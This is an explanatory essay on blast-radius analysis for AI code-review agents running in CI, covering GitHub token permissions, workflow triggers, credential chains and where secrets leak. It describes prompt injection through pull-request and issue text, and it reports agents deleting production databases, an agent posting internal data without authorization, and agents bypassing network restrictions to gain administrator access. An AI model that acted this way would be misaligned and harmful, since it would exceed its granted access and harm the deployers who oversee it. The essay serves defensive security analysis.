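# Blast-radius analysis for AI coding and code-review agents: what a compromised agent could read, post and reveal

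## What question does blast-radius analysis answer?

Blast-radius analysis is a way of working out how much damage an adversary could do through one part of a computer system, assuming the adversary already controls that part. Security engineers now apply it to AI agents that write and review code. These agents hold credentials, read text from strangers and publish their own output, often with nobody watching, so their operators have reason to know beforehand what an adversary would gain by taking one over.

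### One pull request

Suppose a company keeps the code of its payment service in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. A contractor finds a rounding error and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others discuss and review before anyone merges it into the main code. The company's CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) system, which automatically builds, tests and releases software, builds the changed code and runs the tests. Meanwhile, a code-review agent, an AI system that reads proposed changes and posts comments or verdicts on them, starts its review.

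Commercial products already work this way. The Copilot agent from GitHub, a code-hosting service, reviews every pull request in repositories whose owners have turned on automatic review, and it gathers context from the whole project. It runs on GitHub Actions, the company's CI/CD service, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). In August GitHub (2026) extended the full review to pull requests from its own coding agent, an AI system that edits code and runs commands to complete programming tasks. It also dropped a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines.

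The agent in the example works on a runner, the machine that executes a CI/CD job, and it matters what else is on that machine. To fetch code and post comments, the agent needs a token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. GitHub creates a new token at the start of every job and limits it to the repository that contains the job. The token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. Tokens, passwords, keys and other credentials are called secrets, and a secret is live if it still works. The runner may also hold other secrets, such as a key to the company's cloud account that the release job needs and that somebody left accessible to every job.

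On most days, the agent posts two comments about the rounding fix and the contractor renames a variable. Blast-radius analysis covers what the agent could do in the same job if an adversary chose its actions.

### A conditional question

The blast radius of an agent is everything an adversary could read, change or disclose through it once it is compromised, meaning that the adversary steers its actions. Blast-radius analysis assumes that the model, its training and the filters around it have all failed, and examines the access tokens, files and network connections available to the agent. Estimating how likely a compromise is is a separate task, which involves studying the model, training and filters themselves.

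If C is the event that an agent is compromised and D is the damage that follows, the expected damage is P(C) × E[D | C]. Blast-radius analysis identifies what damage could follow a compromise, especially in the worst cases, without estimating P(C). The two factors are not quite independent, since an agent with more authority is a more valuable target, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out.

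*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines the term a little more widely, as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorization decision. Its example is a practitioner's report, from spring 2026, of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The company could not recover its backups because the same credentials opened both the database and the backup store. The report is one person's own account and does not establish why the agent deleted the database. The cause hardly affects the blast radius, because an error and an attack would have reached the same two stores.

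For systems in which agents hand work to other agents, *Bounded Agents* (2026) turns the idea into a formula. Each resource r has a weight, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and each agent p has a budget β. The maximal blast radius is the set of resources that lie within the agent's scope and whose weight fits into what remains of the budget:

BR_max(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

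A sub-agent's scope and remaining budget cannot exceed its parent's, so neither can its blast radius. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the scope lists everything the agent can actually reach, and making that list complete is usually the hard part.

*CARI* (2026) uses "blast radius" differently, to mean the share of ten coding agents, belonging to different developers, that one malicious developer managed to compromise. The averages ranged from 84.7 to 98.7 percent depending on the model. This figure measures how readily compromise happens and spreads, whereas the conditional definition assumes that compromise has already happened.

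Software flaws are also a separate matter, because a blast radius can be very large even when every component works as documented. A flaw that lets a program break out of its sandbox gives it a power that nobody granted, and the maker can ship a patch. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (CVE is the public catalogue of product vulnerabilities), Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe an anonymized case from their work at the company Bluebear Security. Three developers had switched off the approval prompts on their coding agents, and their machines held credentials that reached production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The developers had made these temporary tables for debugging, and no production data was lost. But nothing in the setup distinguished a temporary table from a critical one, and a patch would not have helped because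 the exposure came from the permissions.

### How an adversary takes over an agent

An adversary can carry out prompt injection without breaking into a system, by placing text in material that the agent reads and then follows as an instruction. For a code-review agent, that material includes pull requests and issues (the bug reports and requests that people file against a project). *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) adds the repository's code, configuration and documentation. In Goel's small test of a minimal agent built on GPT-5.1, without defences, instructions planted in repository files led to actions outside the task in nine runs out of ten.

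In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A database engine can separate a query from the data in it, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, so nothing inside it reliably distinguishes instructions from content.

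An adversary who steals a token can use it without going through the model. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft as a separate threat, in which the thief presents the token from another machine and the service receives a valid credential. GitHub's per-job token soon expires, but Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) note in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that a long-lived token keeps working outside the agent, the session and the company's own controls.

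The break-in may also happen at the vendor. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a product for guarding credentials, cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to secrets in Spaces, its application-hosting service, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. The incident illustrates how a hosted service gathers many customers' credentials in one place, though the disclosure does not establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

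How far an adversary can reach depends on the route they take. Injected text works through the agent, so it is still subject to any guard, which is a check outside the model that decides who may trigger the agent or which actions go ahead. A thief who holds the token faces only the checks of the service that accepts it. A blast-radius estimate should therefore cover the route that gives an adversary the most reach, and should not assume that the model will behave well.

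### Reading, posting and revealing

If an adversary controlled the agent that reviews the contractor's change, they could read the rest of the payment code and any secrets the runner holds. They could post under a name that the company's developers have learned to trust, and a false approval would do harm even if no secret were involved. They could also reveal private material to someone with no right to it.

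Jarmak warns that read-only access, which often reassures operators, limits what an agent can change but not what it can disclose, since anything the agent can read may leave through its output. The risk of disclosure is greatest when a single agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with outsiders.

A single post can also leak data. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, mention an AI agent at Meta that posted to an internal forum without authorization in March 2026 and exposed operational data for two hours. The agent harmed the company that had deployed it. Zhang and Jiang argue that safety benchmarks mostly overlook harm to deployers because the benchmarks' designers were thinking of agents that help criminals harm third parties.

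### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

The underlying worry predates AI agents by half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on private data. If the service does its job badly, the customer can see the wrong output, but if it passes the data to its owner, there is generally no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and listed ways a service could leak data. It could write to a file that its owner can read, encode information in the bill, which the owner must see, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the signal from the machine's performance. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and the load as a covert one, a path that nobody intended for information.

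A review comment can leak data the way Lampson's bill can. The agent has to produce it and outsiders may be able to read it, so it is an exit channel, meaning an output of the agent that an adversary can observe. In Lampson's 1973 example, the adversary owned the service, whereas a code-review agent from an honest vendor can end up following a stranger's instructions after reading text the stranger wrote.

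Lampson considered total isolation, in which a program may not call any other program, but rejected it as impractical. Modern attempts at confinement have a milder version of this problem. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) assumes the coding agent is compromised and checks each of its requests outside the model. The defence contained 72 of 74 attacks in the author's own test suite, but it also broke three of seven ordinary workflows, including the one that commits changes to the repository.

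Least privilege applies earlier, to the privileges a program is given. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked that every program and every user work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They wrote that the main purpose was to limit "the damage that can result from an accident or error", which is also the reasoning behind blast-radius analysis. Applying this rule requires knowing what the job is, as the developer of a phone app does. An agent gets its task in a few ordinary sentences and works out the steps as it goes, so, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, nobody can set the right permissions at installation. Goel observes that in practice operators often grant more permissions than the task needs.

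The third idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory. To allow this, staff had given the compiler permission to write to the whole directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

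Hardy could not trace the problem to any particular line of code. The compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for which purpose. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

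The review agent corresponds to the compiler, and the contractor to the user. The contractor cannot read the cloud key on the runner, but the agent can. If text in the pull request leads the agent to copy that key into a comment, every service along the way receives a valid request from an authorized account. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines R as the set of all permitted pairs of party and resource, and states the condition as (user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

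An AI agent is not an exact match for Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that its authority passes through a chain of people, services and other agents, and that the hostile request arrives inside a document rather than as an explicit command. These differences weaken Hardy's cure. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output as distinct operations, so each could have its own capability, but a language model takes in the company's instructions and the contractor's text as one stream.

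David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that designers can make its confusion rarer and less harmful but cannot rule it out. The article recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reviewing the contractor's change could read no more than the contractor could.

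### Would better models make the question idle?

Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and some models resist better than others. If that training brings the chance of compromise close to zero, blast-radius analysis assumes a case that hardly ever arises, while the restrictions that follow from it slow people down every day. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes much of this, acknowledging that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks and that controls outside it require engineering effort and make agents less useful.

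A model might refuse 999 of every 1,000 hostile instructions, but when it follows the remaining one, its token still grants the same permissions. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe this in *SoK* as a mismatch between fixed permissions and trustworthiness that varies from moment to moment. Jarmak argues that a warning in the prompt does not help either, because it changes the agent's instructions but not what the agent can reach. David C puts the upper limit on damage at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker who steals the token can use it without having to persuade the model.

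Robustness lowers the expected damage, and it may be most of the protection needed for an agent that can read only public code and post only comments. But one failure is enough to cause serious damage if the agent can reach release keys, so making failure unlikely is a poor substitute for restricting the agent's permissions.

More capable models can also make the question more pressing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some model-level safeguards disabled, in which agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around their network restrictions. Without direction from an outside attacker, they compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The operators had blocked direct connections but allowed package downloads, and the package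 service could send requests to the wider internet on the agents' behalf. The agents could therefore reach well beyond what their own permissions appeared to allow.

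## How is an agent's real reach worked out from its permissions?

A list of an agent's permissions shows only where an adversary would start. Suppose the agent that reviews the contractor's change may read the payment repository and post comments there, and a file in that repository holds a working key to a second repository. An adversary who controls the agent can use the key to open the second repository, even though no settings page links the agent to it. Blast-radius analysis therefore separates granted permissions, which are what the agent's own tokens and tools formally allow, from effective reach, which also includes everything unlocked by credentials found within those permissions and by any further credentials those lead to.

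To work out an agent's effective reach, an analyst lists the identities and tokens the agent can use, its tools, the files and variables on its runner, the network addresses it can contact, and the later jobs that act on its output. The analyst then checks what each credential gives access to, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. GitHub's permission system is a useful example because many coding agents run on GitHub, which documents its rules in detail.

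### Identities and tokens

An agent on GitHub Actions can act under several identities at once. It has the token that GitHub creates for the job. It may also have a token for a GitHub App, which is an integration with its own identity, or a personal token that a developer stored as a secret. Each token has different limits, so each needs its own entry in the inventory.

GitHub divides the job token's permissions into scopes, such as contents (the code), issues, pull requests, packages and deployments. The workflow, the file that defines what GitHub Actions runs and when, can set each scope to read, write or none. According to GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs*, it can do this for all its jobs or for a single one, and once it sets any scope, the scopes it leaves out are set to none.

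If the workflow names no scopes, its token gets one of two defaults, which administrators choose between. *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, a 2025 copy of GitHub's reference table, lists both. The restricted default lets the token read code and packages and do little else, while the permissive one lets it read and write in nearly every scope. The OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, notes that in projects created before February 2023, a workflow without explicit permissions gets write access to everything unless somebody has changed the setting. The same workflow file can therefore give a review agent read access to the code in one repository and write access in another.

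Most workflows also run actions, which are reusable components that other people publish, and many agents are actions. An action can use the job token even if the workflow never passes it on, according to GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*. An operator therefore can't remove an agent's access to the token by leaving it out of the agent's inputs.

A GitHub App starts with no permissions, and its developer selects them from four classes, covering repositories, organizations, enterprises and individual accounts. Whoever installs the app can give it access to chosen repositories or to all of an organization's repositories, as the consultancy Xebia's *GitHub access tokens explained* describes. An app's token may therefore give access to hundreds of repositories, compared with one for the job token.

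The kind of app token matters too. A request made with an installation token succeeds or fails on the app's permissions alone, whereas a user access token also depends on what the user may do, GitHub explains. If P_app and P_user are the two sets of permissions, the tokens allow:

installation token: P_app
user access token: P_app ∩ P_user

For example, when an app with write access to a repository acts for a user who has only read access, the app can only read the repository. A user access token thus partly enforces the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing, but only if the user is that party. If an employee starts a review of text the contractor wrote, the agent can still do everything that both the app and the employee are allowed to do.

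Some permissions need a separate check because they change what later runs can do. An app needs the "Workflows" permission, as well as permission to edit code, to edit workflow files through Git. An agent with both can propose or make changes to the rules it runs under.

### How the triggering event changes a run

GitHub starts a workflow when an event occurs, such as a new pull request or comment, and the type of event partly determines what the run can do. Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account. The table shows the usual arrangement for a public repository. "As configured" means the value comes from the workflow's own settings or the default.

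| Event | Workflow file that runs | Job token | Other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | the contributor's version | read-only | withheld |
| `pull_request` from a branch of the same repository | the proposed version | as configured | available |
| `pull_request_target` | the version on the default branch | as configured, can include write access | available |
| `issue_comment` | the version on the default branch | as configured | available |
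| `workflow_run`, after another workflow | the version on the default branch | as configured, can include write access | available |

GitHub restricts `pull_request` runs from forks because the contributor controls the workflow file. People who can push a branch to the repository already have write access, so their pull requests get the usual token and secrets. RunsOn, a runner provider, lists two exceptions. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, gets a read-only token and only the secrets set aside for it. Administrators of private repositories can choose to send write tokens and secrets to runs from forks, which removes the protection in the first row of the table.

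The `pull_request_target` event is for jobs that respond to outsiders' pull requests but need more permissions, for example to add labels. It runs the workflow from the repository's default branch and by default executes nothing from the fork. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, this is why the job can safely have secrets and a write token. The job is no longer safe if its author has it fetch the fork's code and build or test it, because the contributor's code then runs with the repository's secrets. GitHub advises only inspecting such code as data.

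A conventional program can follow that advice, but a code-review agent may not be able to. It has to read the contributor's code, title and description, and a language model does not reliably distinguish content from instructions. If the agent has tools, reading that text can trigger actions that would otherwise require executing the code. An analyst should therefore treat a `pull_request_target` run as exposed whenever the agent reads the contributor's text, even if the job never builds the code.

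GitHub has tightened the rules for this event several times. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard code-fetching step that refuses common ways of fetching a fork's pull request in privileged runs, and it scheduled the same check for older supported versions in July. Workflows pinned to an exact older version do not get the check automatically, and it does not cover code that a job fetches by other means. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced that from that date GitHub would block the event in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allowed it. Private and internal repositories are not affected, so the payment company would have to set up the block itself.

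Secrets can also belong to an environment, a named deployment target such as production, with rules about which branches may use it. Under GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub checks these rules against the temporary merge of the proposed change for a `pull_request` run, but against the default branch for a `pull_request_target` run. If the production environment allows only the default branch, its branch rule blocks the `pull_request` run and lets the `pull_request_target` run through. A required human approval could still stop both.

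The inventory should also record who can cause each event. Anyone can normally open an issue or a pull request in a public repository. By default, every user with write access can trigger workflows through events inside the repository, but administrators can now set separate rules for people, apps and GitHub Copilot, as GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes.

### Tools, files and network access

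The analyst next records what each of the agent's tools can do and whose credentials it uses. If a tool for searching the company's ticket system runs on another server with its own password, the agent can read tickets even though no ticket password is stored on the runner. A shell lets the agent do whatever the runner's operating system allows the job's account to do, which makes much of the remaining tool list redundant.

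The analyst then lists the files and environment variables that this account can read, including files the task does not need. The list has to cover places outside the repository, such as configuration directories and data left over from earlier jobs. Leftover data is mainly a problem on self-hosted runners, which a company operates itself and may reuse. GitHub recommends isolating these machines from internal resources and not reusing them between runs. A stolen job token can also stay valid longer on a self-hosted runner, for up to 24 hours.

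For network access, the analyst lists the destinations the runner can contact and any service that forwards requests for it, such as the package service in the OpenAI incident. A self-hosted runner inside the company's network may also reach databases and administration pages that accept any request from an internal address. This access would not appear in the credential inventory.

### Later jobs

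An agent without write access can still cause changes if another job acts on its output. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in GitHub Actions, the agent gets read-only permissions and a separate job carries out the writes it requests, such as creating an issue or adding a comment. GitHub describes this separation as a way to limit the blast radius, and it does prevent any kind of write that the operator has not listed. The listed kinds still belong in the agent's effective reach, because a compromised agent can request them.

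The older `workflow_run` event does something similar with fewer restrictions. When GitHub (2020) introduced it, the company suggested a workflow that collects a pull-request run's artifacts (the files it saved), analyses them and posts comments. This second workflow can have a write token and secrets. GitHub now tells workflow authors to treat such artifacts as untrusted, since their contents may come from a fork.

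*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in an official example for Google's Gemini command-line agent. One job gave the agent a list of new issues and asked it to choose labels. The next job had write permission and applied the labels to whichever issue numbers the agent returned. The workflow checked the labels but not whether the numbers came from the original list, so text in one issue could lead to a change in another issue or pull request. Google corrected the workflow after the researchers reported it, but by then more than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant.

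GitHub limits some of the ways one job can affect another. If an agent pushes code with the job token, the push does not start another workflow. GitHub documents two exceptions, both for events meant to start workflows on request. RunsOn adds that since June 2026, when a workflow opens a pull request with this token, the checks on it wait until someone with write access approves them. Runs started by `pull_request_target` can read the default branch's cache, which stores files for reuse by later runs, but cannot write to it unless the workflow's author has turned that protection off.

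### Following the credentials

Once the inventory is complete, the analyst can calculate effective reach. Let G be the set of granted permissions. For each credential c, let U(c) be the set of permissions that c unlocks. The effective reach of G is the smallest set E that meets two conditions:

1. G ⊆ E
2. If the permissions in E allow someone to read a live credential c, then U(c) ⊆ E

The word "smallest" keeps out anything that no chain of credentials leads to. Without it, the set of everything the company owns would satisfy both conditions. The calculation starts from the granted permissions and adds to them in rounds:

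E₀ = G
Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ ∪ {all permissions in U(c), for every live credential c readable with Eₙ}

It ends when a round adds nothing, which has to happen eventually because the company has a finite number of resources.

Now take the payment repository, A. The review agent can read A and comment on it. A file in A contains a deploy key, a credential that opens a single repository, and this one opens repository B, which holds the company's deployment scripts. Whoever created the key gave it write access. The chain runs from repository A to the deploy key, and from the deploy key to repository B:

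E₀ = {read A, comment on A}
U(deploy key) = {read B, write B}
E₁ = {read A, comment on A, read B, write B}

If B contains no further live credentials, E₂ equals E₁ and the calculation stops. The agent cannot change the payment code, but an adversary who controls it can rewrite the deployment scripts. If someone had already revoked the deploy key, the agent's effective reach would equal its granted permissions.

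Some credentials need something else to be useful. A database password may work only from inside the company's network, so its rule should require both the password and a position on that network. The deploy key, however, works from anywhere. Even if the runner's firewall blocks the server that hosts B, the adversary could have the agent disclose the key in a comment and then use it from another machine, so an analyst should still count B as within reach.

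### A bound for chains of agents

In a system where agents pass work to one another, the analyst would have to repeat this calculation for every agent. The theorem in *Bounded Agents* that a sub-agent's blast radius cannot exceed its parent's offers a shortcut. An agent's scope S there has four parts, namely the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a list X of action combinations that are forbidden within a session. On delegation, the infrastructure combines the parent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

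S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions can only shrink under this rule, and prohibitions can only accumulate. With BR_max again standing for the resources in scope whose weight fits the remaining budget, the theorem states that for every agent pᵢ in the chain and its parent pᵢ₋₁:

BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)

The child's scope cannot include resources outside the parent's, because the rule intersects the parent's resources with another set. The child's remaining budget cannot exceed the parent's, because its ceiling is no higher and whatever the parent has already spent counts against it. The same argument applies to each further delegation.

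*Bounded Agents* gives illustrative weights, calculated from how many people or systems a resource affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. A production database gets 0.88, sending an external email 0.78, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a shared team document 0.40. By default, each delegation lowers the ceiling to 70 percent of its previous value. If all four are in scope, none of the budget has been used and the first agent has a ceiling of 0.9, its maximal blast radius contains all four. Its sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.63, so its maximal blast radius contains only the team document.

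However, the first agent may not be able to use all four resources in one session. The definition compares each weight with the remaining budget separately, and the four weights add up to 2.78. If each use deducts the resource's full weight from the budget, opening the customer record leaves 0.18, which is too little to send the email. BR_max therefore lists the resources the agent could use individually, and it overstates what an adversary could combine within one budget.

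The limit is weaker if the adversary can start another session. The model sets budgets at the start of a session and assumes that the adversary cannot operate across sessions. In the author's own tests, an attack split over two sessions got through. With a code-review agent, a second pull request may be enough to start a new run. An adversary could then use different resources in different runs, and combine them if the first run left data where the second could find it.

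Live secrets in readable files are a more serious problem for the bound. If the scope lists repository A but not B, the formula leaves B out, even when A contains B's deploy key. The model requires every tool call to go through a gateway outside the language model, and the gateway would refuse a request for B. But an adversary who has obtained the key can contact B directly from a machine the gateway does not control. The theorem correctly describes what the gateway will permit. *Bounded Agents* concludes from it that scope and budget limit the damage from a compromised sub-agent, but this containment guarantee does not cover credentials used outside the gateway.

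The theorem still partly holds when secrets are taken into account. If a child's granted permissions are a subset of its parent's, and both would find the same credentials, every chain open to the child is also open to the parent, so the child's effective reach cannot be larger. But agents often run in different places. Suppose a parent on a runner with no credentials delegates a release task to a sub-agent whose runner holds a key to the company's cloud account. The sub-agent has narrower granted permissions than its parent but a wider effective reach. An analyst can use the theorem to check the formal grants, but still has to inspect each runner.

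### Mapping thousands of workflows

Wang and colleagues do this kind of mapping at scale with TaintAWI, a tool that uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted origin and follows it through a program. The origins, called sources, are fields that outsiders can fill in, such as the title and text of an issue or pull request, comments, branch names and commit messages. The end points, called sinks, are places where that text could have an effect.

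TaintAWI looks for two kinds of sink: the prompt of an agent that could use its tools on the outsider's behalf, and a later script that uses a model's answer to change something. TaintAWI cannot predict how a model will respond, so once tainted text enters a prompt, it treats all of the model's output as tainted. It then checks each path for guards, such as a list of approved users in the action's settings or a workflow condition that admits only maintainers. It does not count as guards a list that approves everybody or a prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions.

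The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Each workflow used at least one of the AI-assisted actions they had collected. TaintAWI found tainted paths in 881 workflows. Effective guards blocked the paths in 362 of these, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed every report by hand, rejected 23 and confirmed 496 as exploitable, which is about one in 27 of the workflows examined. Other people had already reported 153 of the confirmed cases, which remained unfixed, and the other 343 were new.

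Issue text was the source in 429 of the confirmed cases and pull-request text in 50. GitHub's new restriction on `pull_request_target` would therefore leave most of these workflows as they are. The researchers also recorded the kinds of effect an outsider could have, with some workflows counted more than once:

| Effect | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Writing to GitHub or calling its interface, for example to edit issues or add labels | 391 |
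| Running shell commands or other tools | 307 |
| Writing files in the job's workspace | 81 |
| Sending data over the network | 4 |

These categories describe immediate effects, and how serious each one is depends on what else the job has access to. Changing a label may do little harm. A shell command could read every file and variable available to the job, so the 307 cases in that row could include much of the damage that the last row appears to rule out.

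Many of the cases are also not independent of each other. In 393 of them, the workflow used GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. The action has no tools of its own, so the danger came from what the workflow did next. Among the 519 reports, 93 workflows had copied an old version of a GitHub template that put the model's answer directly into a shell command. GitHub fixed the template in February 2026, but the copies kept the flaw.

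Only 21 of the 1,033 actions that the researchers examined have a guard of their own, meaning settings that control who may invoke them. Protection is more common in practice than this figure suggests, because 301 of the actions do not use a language model and the most popular action, Anthropic's `claude-code-action`, is among the 21 and appears in 5,212 workflows. Its wide use helps explain why action settings account for most of the guards. They protected 335 of the 881 workflows with tainted paths, while conditions that developers wrote into their own workflows protected only 56, and 29 workflows had both. Operators seem to rely heavily on whatever protection comes with the action they install.

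### Why maps overstate and understate reach

A workflow file does not contain all the settings that apply to it. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) reports a scan that flagged excessive permissions in 102,235 repositories of projects on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The scanner could not check whether an administrator had made the default token read-only, whether a secret required a reviewer's approval, or whether branch protection would block a push. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of repositories where the excessive permissions are exploitable. TaintAWI has the same limitation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that missing secrets, repository policies or broken workflows could make some of its paths hard to use. Its cases count as confirmed if they passed manual review, even if nobody carried out the attack.

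The same map can miss other paths. Wang and colleagues examined 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. TaintAWI missed most of these because it did not yet recognize the actions or script operations involved. This check could not find vulnerabilities that every scanner had missed.

A map of event fields also misses text that the agent fetches itself. The study's own advice to workflow authors is to put only an issue's number into the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. An outsider cannot write instructions into a number, so the map would show no tainted path into the prompt, but the agent still reads the outsider's text. Code-review agents often fetch the proposed changes themselves, which may be one reason why pull requests account for so few of the confirmed cases.

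Maps of workflow files also stop at the job's own permissions and do not follow a deploy key into the next repository. They can therefore understate what an adversary could reach through each workflow, even while overstating how many workflows are exploitable. The analyst can correct for both errors by checking the repository's settings directly and querying the service that issued each credential to find out whether it still works and what it gives access to. Where the answer is unknown, a worst-case estimate should assume the wider access and mark it as an assumption, so that someone can remove it later if the setting turns out to be stricter.

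## Which secrets could a compromised agent read?

The chain from repository A to repository B began with a deploy key in a file. To find other such chains, an analyst needs to know where credentials tend to be. They are often in the developer's environment, and Ganesan (2026) explains in *Agent Authenticator* that agents usually inherit whatever is already there, such as a personal access token or a saved login for a cloud account.

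### Current files and version history

An agent on GitHub reads a repository's files through read access to its contents, and a coding agent on a laptop reads them through the developer's own account. Agents need this access because reviewing a change requires seeing the code around it. But the access covers every file, including any that contain hardcoded secrets, which are passwords or keys that a developer typed into the file to save time.

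The best-known count of hardcoded secrets is in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding and managing secrets. GitGuardian scanned public GitHub, where developers made about 1.94 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets, 34 percent more than the year before. The figure counts strings that its detectors classified as secrets, whether or not they worked.

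Anyone can already read a secret in a public repository, so a compromised agent does not expose it further. Private repositories matter more for the blast radius. GitGuardian found hardcoded secrets in 32.2 percent of internal repositories, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones, and attributes the gap to developers being less careful where they expect no outsiders. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical. Still, an analyst who knows nothing else about the payment repository could reasonably start by assuming about a one-in-three chance that it contains a hardcoded secret.

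Coding agents may also add secrets to the code. GitGuardian found that 3.2 percent of public commits listing Anthropic's Claude Code as co-author in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. By December, the Claude Code rate had fallen to about the human level. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 3.2 percent yearly average is slightly above the highest monthly rate GitGuardian gives, 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August.

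An agent with read access to a repository's contents can also read secrets that have been deleted from its files, because Git, the version-control software that GitHub is built around, keeps the earlier commits. A review agent can use this history, for example, to find out why someone wrote a line that the contractor now wants to change. GitHub's standard step for fetching code downloads only the latest commit unless the workflow specifies more, so the old versions may not be on the runner, but an adversary who controls the agent could download them with the same token. Credentials also spread from a repository into forks, backups and CI/CD logs, according to GitHub's *Secret leakage risks*, and cleaning up the original does not remove those copies.

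### Tool configuration and saved approvals

Many coding agents use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to outside tools and data. A configuration file in the project or the developer's home directory lists the servers to contact and often holds the keys for them. The agent program has to read this file to start its tools, and the model can also open it with its ordinary file access unless something blocks it.

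GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8 percent) worked when it detected them. Setup guides for several popular servers contribute to this by showing keys pasted straight into the file. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53 percent relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 percent used OAuth, a protocol that can issue limited, short-lived tokens.

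Saved command approvals can also contain secrets. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approval as a rule in a settings file in the project folder. The rule can be the whole command, including any database password in it. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported 2,539 secrets from such files and related places in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

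Apiiro searched public code on GitHub from 1 to 3 November and examined 104,185 copies of Claude Code's settings file, according to the Japanese outlet IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Apiiro found 2,539 secrets, of which 1,379 were in 1,122 of those copies, or about one file in 93. Another 734 survived only in earlier versions of the file. The rest came from places such as shared settings files and transcripts of conversations with agents, which InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) also lists. Secrets accumulate as developers approve more commands. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

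Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared together with the address of a public host. It did not test the credentials, so nobody knows how many worked, although one organization confirmed that its key was live. Apiiro has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for finding secrets, which it advertises in *Secrets Security*. Another security company, Lakera, found the same problem on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Of the roughly 46,500 packages it scanned, 428 included the settings file and 33 of those files held live credentials, according to bdtechtalks, in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*.

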